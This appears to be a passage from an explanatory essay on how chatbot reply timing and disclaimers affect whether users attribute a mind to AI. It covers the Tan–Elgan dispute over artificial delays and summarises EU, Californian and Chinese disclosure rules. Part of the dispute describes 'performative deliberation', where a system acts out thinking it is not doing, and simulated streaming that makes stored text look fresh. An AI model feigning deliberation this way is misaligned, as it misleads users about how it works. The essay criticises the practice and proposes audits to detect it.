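Timing can also be part of a design that discourages people from seeing a mind. *The Role of Robotic Response Speed in De-anthropomorphisation of AI Chatbots* (Manoj, Poonia and colleagues, 2025) compared two chatbots. One replied with the same timing to everything. The other answered factual questions quickly, to emphasise that it was a computer, but delayed its answers to questions about emotions or opinions and added disclaimers that it was artificial. In a user survey, the delayed answers with clear disclaimers reduced mistaken attributions of human qualities.

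This result seems to conflict with the finding that a delay can make an answer look more thoughtful, and with studies in which delays made chatbots seem more human. The disclaimer may explain the difference, since telling users directly that the chatbot has no feelings could outweigh a pause that suggests it does. The delay may even have worked against the design, because a considerate friend would also answer a question about a date at once but hesitate over one about grief.

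According to the technology writer Mike Elgan, Tan's team at New York University also advises quick answers to simple questions and slower ones to complex questions such as moral dilemmas, so that the pace suits the gravity of the request. Tan's team expects this timing to make a chatbot seem more thoughtful, whereas the other team expects it to make a chatbot seem more mechanical.

Testing the delay and the disclaimer separately would take four versions of the chatbot, each giving the same answers to the same emotional questions:

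| | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| **Quick answer** | Baseline | Effect of the disclaimer alone |
| **Delayed answer** | Effect of the delay alone | The Heriot-Watt design |

If people take a delay as a sign of thought, they should attribute the most mind to a chatbot that answers slowly without a disclaimer, and the least to one that answers quickly with a disclaimer. In that case, designers who want a chatbot to seem less human should keep the disclaimer and drop the delay. If the delay alone lowers perceived mind, people presumably take it as a sign of a machine at work. The result may depend on users' experience, since a delayed chatbot felt more like company to newcomers and less so to experienced users.

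### The dispute over artificial delay

Tan and colleagues suggest that makers of writing and research tools might deliberately slow the tools' replies. They draw on the idea of positive friction, a small obstacle that makes people stop and think. In research they cite, well-designed delays helped people tell good advice from bad and made them less likely to rely too heavily on AI. A learning tool could use the pause to ask a student what a good answer should include. Tan told Washington Square News (2026), New York University's student newspaper, that it isn't good for answers to arrive so fast that people don't read them.

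Elgan (2026) calls such delays unethical in *AI researchers want AI to fake "thinking"*. Participants in Tan's experiment believed something false, since the length of the wait had nothing to do with the question or the answer. Elgan thinks researchers who discover such a misconception should correct it, not build it into products. He accepts that loading animations and fake progress bars also mislead people, but nobody thinks a background-check website is conscious, while many people suspect that a chatbot is. He would make answers as fast as possible.

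Tan and colleagues agree with Elgan more than Elgan's criticism suggests. They warn that a delay can become "performative deliberation", a term they take from research on deceptive interfaces for a system acting out mental effort it isn't making. They expect novices to be more easily misled than experts, and say even a short artificial wait could be dangerous in healthcare or finance. In their view, a delay that comes from real computation needs little justification, but a company that sets the pace to influence users should explain the pace or let users control it.

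Delays differ in whether they can help users without making them falsely believe that the system is thinking. A delay intended to give the user time to think should still work after the user learns its purpose. For example, the tool could announce that it will hold its answer for nine seconds so that the user can form their own answer first. A delay meant to make the system look thoughtful probably loses its effect once people know that the system had finished long before. An audit could check this by adding a version that explains the delay. If the benefit disappears, the delay was working by misleading people.

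By this standard, Tan's results give little support for artificial delay. The delay raised ratings of thoughtfulness, but the experiment didn't test whether people made better decisions or noticed more errors. Only five participants, all of whom had waited nine seconds, described using the time productively, for example to plan their next question. But Elgan overstates the danger when he says researchers want slow answers so that people will trust them more. Trust was one of the ratings the delay did not reliably change.

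Elgan also suggests that random delays, unconnected to the importance of a question, might teach people that AI doesn't think as they do. But they could have the opposite effect, since irregular delays in the experiments on robots' reaction times made people more likely to believe that a human was in control. A chatbot that always took the same short time would probably seem more mechanical.

Compar:IA's programmers intended to use simulated streaming for their stored answers. A company could use the same technique to make old text look newly written.

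### What the rules cover

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain its four main duties:

- Providers must design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI.
- Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect.
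- Organisations that use emotion recognition, or that sort people by biometric data, must tell the people affected.
- Organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest, must disclose that AI made them.

People must get this information by their first interaction or exposure. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, according to a European Commission press release (2026).

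None of the four duties limits how human a system may look or sound, or how quickly it may reply, though the Act does set a time for the disclosure. The duty on emotion recognition comes closest to regulating responsiveness, since it may apply to a voice companion that adjusts its replies to the feelings it detects in a user's voice. Even then, the organisation only has to tell people that the system does this.

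California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026 and also relies on disclosure. Operators must make clear that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and must remind users they know are minors of this at least every three hours. The three-hour rule applies to these reminders, not to how quickly the chatbot replies.

China's rules go further in regulating how a system behaves. The Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services came into force on 15 July 2026. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) describes their scope as AI that simulates human personality traits, thinking patterns and communication styles in continuous emotional interaction with users. These services may not produce content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour or trigger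 extreme emotional reactions. Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* reports that the measures limit what models may do and make providers liable for breaches. A companion's pauses and backchannels are arguably part of its communication style, so its timing could help bring it within the measures' scope. But the scope definition only determines which services are covered, not how they must time their replies.

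A separate Chinese regulation might give audits an official role. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the rules, issued in March 2026, require ethics committees for AI work that carries ethical risks and expert review for some high-risk activities that affect people's behaviour or emotions. Reviewers could reasonably ask which features of an AI companion make users think it has feelings.

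Disclosure mainly tells users whether they are talking to a human. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told participants they were talking to a chatbot, and instructed the chatbot not to pretend to be human or claim human characteristics. Three-quarters of participants in the first study still rated it as at least somewhat conscious. A notice that satisfies the law can therefore leave most of the impression of mind in place.

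Timing could still matter under Article 50 because providers do not have to tell people they are dealing with AI when that is obvious. In typed chat, a long answer that appears within a second is one of the clearest signs of a machine. A provider that relies on this exception and then slows its chatbot to a human pace would remove some of the evidence that made disclosure unnecessary.
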